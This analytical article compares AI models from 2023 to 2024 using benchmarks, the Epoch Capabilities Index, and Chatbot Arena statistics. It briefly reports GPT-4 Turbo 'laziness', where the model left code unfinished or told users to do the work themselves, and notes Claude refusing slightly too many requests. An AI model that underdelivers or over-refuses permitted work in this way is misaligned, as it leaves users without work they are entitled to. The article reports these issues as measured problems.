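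Votes from users provide more independent evidence. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that ran the leaderboard, gave the March snapshot a rating of 1201 in December 2023 and the June snapshot 1152. With that 49-point difference, voters would be expected to prefer the March snapshot's answer about 57% of the time. LMSYS was surprised by the result and suspected it might be an artifact. The Arena had dropped the March snapshot after the switch in June, so the two had faced different opponents and possibly different kinds of users.

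LMSYS therefore put the March snapshot back into the Arena, and its results held up over the first 1,000 new votes. In spring 2024, Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported ratings of 1185 for the March snapshot, from more than 33,000 votes, and 1158 for the June one, from more than 51,000. The gap had nearly halved, and voters would be expected to prefer the March snapshot about 54% of the time. Together with the index, these ratings make a modest decline between the snapshots more likely than not. Any decline was far smaller than the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%.

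### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

A second wave of complaints followed the release of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Users reported that GPT-4 gave simplified answers, left out parts of programs or told them to do the work themselves. CIO Dive reported that Ethan Mollick's informal tests suggested the complaints might be true, although Mollick thought the system was still capable of the tasks.

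On 8 December, OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" in a post from ChatGPT's account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". After some readers took this to mean that the model had altered itself, OpenAI rejected that idea in a follow-up post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. It explained that a new model might do worse on only a subset of prompts, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice. The November update could therefore have caused a problem that became obvious only in December.

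Others proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the current date, so the idea was testable. Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API, with instructions that set the date in May or December. Willison quoted Lynch's results from 477 answers for each month. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average (4,086 against 4,298 on Lynch's measure of length), and the reported probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below one in four million.

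The effect was small despite the low p-value. Lynch's figures imply that if one answer were picked at random from each month, the December answer would be longer roughly 40% of the time. Lynch also compared only two months on a single task, so the test cannot separate a seasonal effect from an arbitrary response to a different date. CIO Dive reported that some users could not reproduce the result, and Zaharia told the publication that the small difference might well be due to chance. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* also treated the hypothesis as unproven. Even if the hypothesis were correct, a 5% drop in length would not explain refusals to finish a task.

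The makers of Aider, a tool that edits code with language models, measured the problem more directly. They assembled 89 Python tasks that tended to make GPT-4 Turbo write comments such as "add logic here" instead of code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that the November model initially scored 20% and left such comments in 12 of the tasks. The same model was about three times less "lazy" by Aider's measure when asked to present its edits as unified diffs, another standard format, so, as with the happy numbers, it could do more than its usual behavior suggested.

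On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, which it said was intended to reduce "laziness" and complete tasks such as code generation more thoroughly. The company did not explain what had gone wrong or what it had changed, according to CDOTrends' *OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo Update Fixes Laziness Problem*. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). But Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new snapshot left more code unfinished in Aider's test than any earlier GPT-4 model, and *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (Aider, 2024) found the April snapshot even worse. The test's tasks came from one programming tool and were chosen to provoke laziness, so OpenAI may still have reduced it elsewhere.

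### Why outsiders could not settle the matter

Researchers could compare GPT-4 snapshots because OpenAI kept old ones available in the API. But most of the complaints came from people using ChatGPT, where OpenAI could change the model, its hidden instructions or its settings, and nobody outside the company could rerun an earlier version. Users could only compare new answers with saved conversations or with their memory of how good GPT-4 had been.

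A handful of saved conversations is poor evidence of a decline because a language model's answers vary at random. Chen and colleagues asked two snapshots of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, and 2.8% of the March snapshot's answers changed, compared with 7% of the June snapshot's. Detecting a small decline therefore requires many answers to the same prompts from before and after the suspected change, and few users had collected these before they became suspicious. Users also tried harder tasks over time, which could make an unchanged model seem worse, as Welinder had suggested. OpenAI had internal evaluations that might have resolved the question, but it did not publish them with the June snapshot.

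Statistical methods for this problem have since improved. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compare answers from a suspect service with answers from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether they differ by more than random variation would explain. The test can detect many kinds of alteration with only about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the models Meta had released.

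The Llama models are open-weight, so Gao and colleagues could run their own copy for comparison. GPT-4's weights were not public, so an outsider would have needed answers saved from before the change. Even then, the test could show only that the service had changed. Judging whether it had become worse would require graded tasks or votes like those in the Arena.

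## February to April 2024: the first rivals to match GPT-4

Within three weeks in early 2024, four companies presented models meant to compete with GPT-4. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February, and Mistral AI released Mistral Large on 26 February. Anthropic followed with Claude 3 Opus on 4 March and Inflection AI with Inflection-2.5 on 7 March. All four models were proprietary, and none of the companies disclosed its training data.

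On 8 March, Willison (2024) wrote in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* that only four weeks earlier GPT-4 had been the undisputed leader, both on benchmarks and in the opinion of people who spent serious time with language models. He now counted four models that scored near or above GPT-4 and were also good to use. He considered all four contenders, but not all of them better than GPT-4, and he thought Mistral Large might fall slightly short. Opus impressed him most. It had several times written working JavaScript from complex prompts on which GPT-4 had failed, and people he knew who evaluated models closely were calling it the first model to clearly beat GPT-4. His list left out Gemini Ultra, which Google had opened to the public in February.

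### Claude 3 Opus and the GPT-4 scores beside it

Opus was the largest of three new models, ahead of Sonnet and Haiku. Synthedia's *Anthropic Says it Just Dethroned GPT-4*, an analysis from launch day, counted ten public benchmarks on which Anthropic's figures put Opus ahead. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it the first model from another company to beat GPT-4 consistently, while noting that Anthropic had reported the scores itself. The ten comparisons in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) are not equally informative:

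| Test | Opus | GPT-4 | Lead | Known differences in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 96.4% | 96.3% | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag | 95.4% | 95.3% | 0.1 | – |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 86.4% | 0.4 | – |
| DROP | 83.1 | 80.9 | 2.2 | – |
| GSM8K | 95.0% | 92.0% | 3.0 | Only GPT-4 had solved examples |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 86.8% | 83.1% | 3.7 | Google tested GPT-4 |
| MATH | 61% | 52.9% | 8 | Google tested GPT-4 |
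| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 35.7% | 14.7 | GPQA's creators tested GPT-4 |
| MGSM | 90.7% | 74.5% | 16.2 | Google tested GPT-4, with solved examples |
| HumanEval | 84.9% | 67.0% | 17.9 | OpenAI tested GPT-4 before post-training |

Three of the ten leads are smaller than half a point. The MMLU lead is about one standard error, and ARC Challenge and HellaSwag left little room to improve on GPT-4's score. The HumanEval lead, at nearly four standard errors, is too large to be due to chance, but it has the same flaw as Gemini Ultra's lead on that test.

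Anthropic also gave Opus some of the exams OpenAI had given GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher on the LSAT (163 to 161) and on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. Opus did better on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam (85% to 75.7%) and scored twice as high on one of the school mathematics contests.

GPQA Diamond is the best evidence that Opus was ahead of GPT-4 in at least one area. Anthropic found that scores varied a lot from run to run, so it averaged ten runs and shuffled the answer options each time. With only 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models is about 5 points, and Opus's lead is three times that. GPT-4's score of 35.7% is older and less well documented. It may belong to the June snapshot rather than the original model, because GPQA appeared in November 2023, after OpenAI had switched to that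 snapshot. GPT-4 also scored 39% when the benchmark appeared, probably with a different prompt, and Opus's score is still 11 points higher than that.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Critics of Anthropic's table objected that most of its GPT-4 scores dated from March 2023. By the time Opus appeared, OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 Turbo for four months. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, but left those scores out of the table.

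The old scores were the right ones for judging whether anyone had matched the original GPT-4. But a headline about dethroning GPT-4 suggested that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, which those scores could not show.

OpenAI published a fairer comparison in April, when it released the software that it used to test its own models. The software mostly asks questions in plain words, without solved examples (DROP is an exception, with three), and lets the model reason before it answers. OpenAI also ran Opus through it. Ecosyste.ms (2024), a site that indexes open-source software, kept a copy of the results:

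| Test | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.7% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| GPQA | 42.5% | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| MATH | 64.3% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| HumanEval | 83.7% | 84.8% | 88.2% |
| MGSM | 87.1% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| DROP | 83.2 | 79.0 | 86.0 |

Opus and the November version of GPT-4 Turbo were about a point apart on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. Opus was slightly ahead on MGSM and clearly behind on DROP. Its 18-point lead on HumanEval shrank to one point in this comparison, so much of the original lead probably came from comparing Opus with a GPT-4 that had not yet gone through post-training.

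Opus kept a sizeable lead only on GPQA, where it was 7 points ahead. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so the lead is probably real. Opus also scored higher in Epoch AI's own tests on GPQA Diamond, with 47% against 42% for the November GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI does not seem to have handicapped its competitor, despite its interest in the outcome. In its rerun, Opus scored three points higher on MATH than Anthropic had reported and almost the same on GPQA. It scored four points lower on DROP and nearly three lower on MMLU, though only Anthropic's MMLU prompt included solved examples. Changing only the standing instructions that precede each question moved Opus's scores on DROP and HumanEval by about two points.

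### A tie on the index and a lead on GPQA

Opus scores 126.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Opus's 90% interval, 122.1 to 128.9, lies inside GPT-4's. With this 0.3-point margin, Opus ended GPT-4's lead of roughly a year, which Epoch AI describes as the longest any model has held. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

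A lead of 0.3 index points should barely be visible on any single test. In the index's formula, each index point adds at most a quarter of the benchmark's slope to the expected score. Even on ARC-AGI, where the slope is a steep 0.21, a 0.3-point lead adds at most about 1.6 percentage points. The gap on GPQA Diamond is at least seven times that.

This is partly because the original GPT-4 was tested mostly on old benchmarks, which can't distinguish it from better models. On WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K, its scores are within three points of the best that Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists for any model. The index can therefore place GPT-4 only roughly, and small changes in the data shift its position. Epoch AI's pages on individual models, which used a later calculation in December 2026, show Opus about four points ahead instead of 0.3, but even that lead is less than half the width of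 GPT-4's interval.

Opus also trailed GPT-4 on some measures. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's result is 5 minutes 22 seconds, while Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Opus* lists 3 minutes 57 seconds for Opus. Epoch AI also puts Opus a point behind GPT-4 on MMLU, at 85% to 86%, the reverse of the order in Anthropic's table.

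*Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that Opus made "significant advances over GPT-4" on WeirdML, a benchmark of hard programming tasks. However, that comparison used GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, which scores about four index points below the original. Opus also took first place in Chatbot Arena's public votes that spring.

Opus was probably about as capable as the original GPT-4 overall and markedly better at difficult science questions. People who used it mainly for code, as Willison did, had good reasons to prefer it, but the available programming scores do not show a large advantage over GPT-4 Turbo, which they could have used instead.

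### Gemini 1.5 Pro

Gemini 1.5 Pro attracted attention mainly for its million-token context window (the amount of text it could take in at once). At release, it scored higher than GPT-4 on some general benchmarks and lower on others, according to Google's figures, which Anthropic copied into its own table. It scored 81.9% on MMLU, 4.5 points below GPT-4, and trailed by two to three points on DROP and HellaSwag. It led by about six points on MATH and 14 on MGSM, and those leads deserve some weight because Google had tested both models. The two models were within a point of each other on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K.

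A model with that record is plausibly GPT-4-level, but outsiders had trouble checking it. In early April, OpenAI left Gemini 1.5 Pro out of its reruns because Google limited the number of requests and did not yet offer pay-as-you-go access.

The index has no score for the February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The May 2024 version scores 127.2 (122.6 to 129.4), a point above GPT-4, but Google had improved the model considerably by then. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June, lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.7% on MATH, up from 58.5% in Anthropic's previous comparison, and at 84.1% on HumanEval, up from 71.9%. The February version would probably have scored somewhat lower than the May one, but it could still have tied with GPT-4.

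### Mistral Large

Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) presented Mistral Large as second to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. On the day the model was released, Willison wrote in *Mistral Large* (2024) that its benchmark scores were not quite as good as GPT-4's. The idea that it was in the same class as GPT-4 came from Willison's later post.

Mistral Large scores 121.0 (113.6 to 124.0) on the index, 5.2 points below the original GPT-4 and about 60% of the way to it from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The intervals overlap, so parity is possible but unlikely. Mistral Large is weakest in mathematics. On the hardest problems in MATH, Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* reports a score of 24%, against 40% for the November GPT-4 Turbo and 37% for Opus.

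Epoch AI lists Mistral Large's MMLU score as 69%, below that of Mistral AI's smaller Mixtral, while Mistral AI reported 81.2% for Mistral Large. The 12-point difference suggests a problem with the test conditions, so the index score may be somewhat too low. But even Mistral AI's figure is five points below GPT-4's.

The other is that "GPT-4" by then meant several models. Mistral Large is less than a point behind the June 2023 snapshot, which scores 121.9. A developer who used that snapshot through the API could reasonably have found the two models about equally good, which makes Willison's "same class" easier to defend.

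### Inflection-2.5

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) contains the most precise claim of the four and the hardest to check. The company called its model competitive with GPT-4 and said it achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance on a range of tasks with 40% of the training compute.

Reporting a model's performance as 94% of GPT-4's makes the gap between them look small. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU, 81% of GPT-4's score of 86.4%. A model with 94% of GPT-4's score would get 81.2%, which closes about two thirds of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The remaining five points are far more than sampling error. Inflection AI's average included other tests, so its model need not have scored exactly 81.2% on MMLU, but ratios make gaps look small on any benchmark where weak models also score well.

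Some of the comparisons used GPT-4 results reported by others, including a HumanEval+ score from May 2023. On an old physics exam for graduate applicants, Inflection-2.5 reached the 85th percentile of human test takers when the company took the most common of eight answers to each question, and came close to the top score with 32 answers. The company excluded some questions with images. It was more careful with MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. It found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples had wrong reference answers or flawed premises, and published a corrected version.

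The claim that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute is also hard to check because OpenAI had never disclosed GPT-4's figure, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *Inflection-2.5*. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 40% would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ Inflection AI had already used for its previous model, Inflection-2. Either the new model used less compute than its predecessor or, more likely, the company assumed a larger figure for GPT-4, of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. Inflection-2.5 may well have been efficient to train, but the 40% figure alone doesn't show how much compute it used.

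Two weeks after the release of Inflection-2.5, Microsoft in effect acquired Inflection AI (Willison's phrase was "sort-of acquired"), and further development of its models became unlikely. Few outsiders had time to learn more about Inflection-2.5. The index has no score for it, so the main evidence is the company's own. By that evidence, the model fell a little short of GPT-4.

### OpenAI's reply in April

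On 9 April, five weeks after Opus came out, OpenAI released a new snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo. It improved most in mathematics, scoring 73.4% on MATH in OpenAI's *simple-evals* table, nine points above either earlier version. It gained about seven points on GPQA, which erased Opus's lead on that benchmark. HotHardware's *OpenAI ChatGPT GPT-4 Turbo Gets A Mid-Life Boost* also reported gains on MGSM and DROP.

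The figures in Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* broadly agree. The new snapshot and Opus both score 47% on GPQA Diamond. The snapshot leads on the hardest MATH problems, 47% to 37%, and its METR time horizon is longer, at 6 minutes 34 seconds. Opus leads on MMLU, 85% to 81%. In Anthropic's June table, GPT-4 Turbo was ahead of Opus on four of the six tests for which both had scores under the same procedure. The update was not a clear improvement for programmers, because it left code unfinished in Aider's test.

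The April snapshot scores 127.6 (123.0 to 128.8) on the index, which put OpenAI back in first place, 1.1 points ahead of Opus. It is also 1.6 points above the November GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 126.0, no better than the original GPT-4.

### Which models matched GPT-4

Claude 3 Opus is the strongest candidate for the first rival to match the original GPT-4, because the evidence includes tests by Epoch AI and by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Gemini 1.5 Pro probably matched it too, although the February version is less well documented. Mistral Large most likely did not, and Inflection-2.5 scored slightly below GPT-4 in Inflection AI's own figures. Willison was right that rivals had caught up with GPT-4, but two of the four models he named probably fell slightly short.

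None of the four clearly surpassed GPT-4. Opus had a convincing lead on GPQA Diamond and a probable one in mathematics, but it was level on MMLU and the index and behind on METR's tasks. There is a stronger case that OpenAI's April snapshot surpassed the original GPT-4. It scored 20 points higher on MATH than the original did in Google's testing, and about 14 points higher on GPQA than the 35.7% in Anthropic's table. However, the testers and prompts differed, and the snapshot's interval on the index lies entirely within the original's. Thirteen months after GPT-4's release, the highest-scoring model on the market led it by 1.4 index points, whereas GPT-4 had led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13.

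## During 2024: small gaps at the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in March 2024, first place changed hands several more times that year. At the end of the year, the top two models were only about ten rating points apart. Many people took this small gap as the clearest sign that the leading companies had converged. The strength of that evidence depends on what a rating point means and what voters asked the models.

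### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Voters therefore cannot favor a model for its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

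Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in a March 2024 paper for LMSYS. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast roughly 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. LMSYS discarded conversations that named a model or company. It paired models of similar strength more often, because those comparisons were the least certain.

LMSYS turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model has a strength ξ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

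$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a computer fits all the strengths together, so the ratings can compare two models that have never met. The leaderboard multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds a constant, which makes them look like chess ratings. In terms of the ratings R, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

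With a 15-point gap, the stronger model would win about 52% of decided votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−15/400)) ≈ 0.52.

| Rating gap | Stronger model's share of decided votes | Votes needed to tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | about 19,000 |
| 15 points | 52% | about 2,100 |
| 50 points | 57% | about 190 |
| 100 points | 64% | about 50 |

The last column shows how many decided votes between the two models are needed for a lead of that size to exceed its 95% margin of error. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. This also holds for the Arena's ratings, which also use each model's results against all the others.

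Because of this uncertainty, the Arena gave each rating a confidence interval and let models share ranks. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. A model could therefore be joint second despite having a lower rating than several others, as long as only one was clearly better. This rule guarded against ranking a model too low by chance, but not too high.

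### The changes of leader

Opus took first place on about 27 March. In *The king is dead*, Willison (2024) was glad that the best available models came from a company other than OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI's GPT-4o led in May, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took over in August.

By 28 August, Google had lost first place to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro shared second place with xAI's Grok-2. The May version of GPT-4o had dropped to fifth, and Opus to joint 16th with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. In the autumn, Google and OpenAI again traded first place, Google with further experimental Gemini models and OpenAI with updates to GPT-4o.

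### How far the gap shrank

The most widely quoted figures on the narrowing come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. It puts the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on the Arena at 5.4% in early 2025, down from 11.9% in the previous year's edition. The gap between the top two fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024.

These percentages are easy to misread because they compare the ratings themselves, while the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between ratings. In February 2025 the best closed model had 1,385 points and the best open-weight model 1,362, which the report gives as a gap of 1.7%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce that gap to 1.0% without changing any predicted vote. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported that the top model "scored about 12% higher" than the tenth in early 2024, which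 readers could take to mean that it was 12% better.

Converting the percentages into votes avoids the problem. The first and third rows below are approximate because they assume that the leader had about 1,250 points at the time.

| Models compared | Period | Gap in the AI Index | Gap in points | Leader's share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and tenth | Previous year's edition | 11.9% | about 133 | 68% |
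| First and tenth | Early 2025 | 5.4% | about 71 | 60% |
| First and second | 2023 | 4.9% | about 58 | 58% |
| First and second | 2024 | 0.7% | about 10 | 51% |

The gap between the top two models almost closed, but the gaps between companies narrowed less. In February 2025, the best models from Google (1,385), OpenAI (1,366) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (1,362) were within 23 points of one another. xAI came next, 74 points behind DeepSeek, followed by Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI. Google's best model had an expected win rate of 68% in decided votes against Mistral AI's, about the same as the top model had against the tenth-ranked model a year earlier.

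The leading models kept improving even though the gaps between them were small. The original GPT-4 was rated 1185 in spring 2024, 200 points below Google's best model in February 2025. If the scale stayed roughly fixed in between, voters would have preferred the newer model about 76% of the time.

### Easy prompts and hurried voters

Two models can differ greatly in ability and still get similar ratings if most prompts are too easy to reveal the difference. The LMSYS paper describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo judged answers from GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot and Llama 2-70B to 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. On the Arena's scale, those win rates would correspond to gaps of almost 600 points and about 23 points. An overall rating combines results across topics, so it depends on what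 visitors ask.

About a third of the Arena's prompts meet its definition of "hard" and only 5.5% meet its definition of "expert", according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A model 100 points stronger than another on the hard prompts and equal on the rest would win 64% of the votes on hard prompts and 50% on the others, or just under 55% overall. Its lead in the general ranking would be only about 33 points. If the 100-point advantage were limited to expert prompts, the overall lead would be about 5 points, which would take thousands of votes to detect.

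Voters also miss mistakes. LMSYS asked two graduate students to recheck 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, looking up facts and spending three to five minutes on each. The original voters had preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 76% of the contests, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. One student preferred it in 83% (about 270 points) and the other in 89% (about 370 points). The students disagreed on about a fifth of the contests, partly because many prompts have no single right answer, so the exact numbers mean little. But voters' errors tend to push results towards 50%, which makes models look more alike than they are.

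The general Arena ranking could hide large differences on specific tasks. Willison recorded that in late 2024 the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led a separate Arena leaderboard for web programming with 1,213 points, and an experimental Gemini model was second with 1,017. A gap of 196 points means the higher-ranked model wins about three quarters of decided votes between the two. Yet on the general leaderboard in February 2025, Anthropic's best model was 101 points behind Google's. A programmer and someone who wanted casual conversation could reasonably have disagreed about which company was ahead.

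### GPT-4o mini and the effect of style

In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, which entered the Arena's top three. Few people who followed the field closely thought it belonged there. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, argued that nobody would have expected the model to rank near the top on a test of peak ability.

LMSYS responded by publishing a sample of GPT-4o mini's contests. Interconnects reviewed those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the result to GPT-4o mini's distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. Neither has much to do with a model's ability to solve difficult problems, though refusals are a real drawback for users.

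A month later, LMSYS tried to separate style from substance. It added four measurements to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each one, it took the difference between the two answers, divided it by their sum and put the result on a common scale. The chance of winning then depends on style as well as strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

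Here z is the style differences and γ is how much each of them affects the vote. The calculation estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If long answers win more often than the models' other results would predict, it attributes the extra wins to length and lowers the estimated strengths of models that write long answers.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists. Between otherwise equal models, one unit more on the length scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit more on the list scale would raise it to only about 51%. The corrected ranking differed considerably from the original:

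| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

LMSYS called length the dominant factor, but correcting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Opus further than correcting for length alone. Both can be true, because a model's rank depends on how unusual its style is as well as on how much voters care about style, and because headings, lists and length often go together. The critics of GPT-4o mini's rank were largely right. With style controlled, it fell from a tie for sixth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a tie for 11th with the November GPT-4 Turbo. On hard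 prompts, the same correction moved it from fourth to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first.

The correction can also go too far. LMSYS acknowledged that a long answer may win because it is better, for example when it includes the reasoning behind a solution. In that case, removing the advantage of length also removes some credit for substance. The method finds only correlations in existing votes, and LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effect properly. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

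### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a more serious criticism. It accused the Arena's operators, by then known as LMArena, of letting a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that the researchers came from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, including Cohere Labs. Cohere's own models compete on the leaderboard.

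Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. If a company tests N equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error σ, the best of them will on average exceed the true rating by

$$\text{expected bonus} = \sigma \, e_N$$

where e_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, e_N is about 2. With a standard error of 5 points, the best version would look about 10 points better than it is. That is as large as the gap between the top two models at the end of 2024, but far too small to lift a weak model to the top. Fresh votes after release would remove the bonus. They would not remove a second advantage, which is that a company with 27 attempts can find out what Arena voters like and release the version that suits them best.

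The paper's other main complaint was unequal access to data. Companies whose models appear often in the Arena receive more user prompts, which they can use to train later models to do better in the same kind of vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that makers of proprietary models had received 61.4% of the data.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. That policy restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024). LMArena also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share at 40.9%. The two sides probably differed mainly on which models count as open. LMArena's figure leaves about 59% for proprietary models, close to the 61.4% in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, although the two percentages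 may not measure quite the same thing.

The reply answers the charge that the rules were secret well, but the charge of selective disclosure less well. Readers who knew that companies could test several versions still could not tell whether a score was the best of two or the best of 27. Private testing therefore makes the order of the top few models in 2024 and early 2025 less reliable, but it casts little doubt on the larger finding that several companies' models had become close in capability.

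The operators later tightened the rules. Since September 2025, they have marked the score of a model tested before its release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under the rules of April 2026, a company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ (Arena, 2026).

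### The leaderboard in late 2026

Chatbot Arena is now a business called Arena, which reports an annualized run rate of $100 million and more than 10 million monthly users. People still vote between two anonymous answers, but Arena calculates the ratings differently. By August 2025, style control had become the default for ordinary chat. Arena also discards votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns and gives more weight to pairs of models that are rarely compared.

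In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from some single-model chats that it turns into contests between two models. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena corrects for both biases in the same way as it does for style.

Since November 2025, the main column has also given each model its own rank instead of letting models share one. A "rank spread" beside it gives the best and worst positions the model's confidence interval allows. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

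On 22 November 2026, the general leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, and its top scores were closer together than in early 2025. Arena's text leaderboard (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. The leader would be expected to win 51% of votes against the second model and 54% against the tenth. In a table from earlier that month, the top two ratings had margins of error of 10 and 5 points, and any of the top three models could have been the true leader.

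Part of this closeness comes from companies listing many similar models. Six of the top ten were Anthropic's, three were Google's and one was Meta's. Ties also narrow the gap between first and tenth, which was 29 points in the November table but 36 in a version that leaves out tied votes. OpenAI, which had led for much of 2024, had no model in the top 15, and its best model was 50 points behind first place in the version without ties.

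Arena presents this leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat" and now has separate leaderboards for web development, search and work by AI agents. The leaders of 2024 are now far down the everyday chat list. GPT-4o's May 2024 version ranks 236th, Claude 3 Opus 268th and GPT-4o mini 277th, all still ahead of the original GPT-4 at 307th.

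## April to December 2024: open-weight models reach GPT-4's level

At the start of 2024, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Mixtral 8x7B, about eight points below the original GPT-4. An open-weight model passed GPT-4's score in July, and by the end of December another was seven points above it. Eight releases trace the change, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

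| Model | Developer | Release in 2024 | ECI | 90% interval | Difference from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 18 April | 122.6 | 117.3–125.6 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May | 124.6 | 119.0–127.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 7 June | 125.3 | 119.7–126.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 July | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 24 July | 127.5 | 122.6–129.2 | +1.3 |
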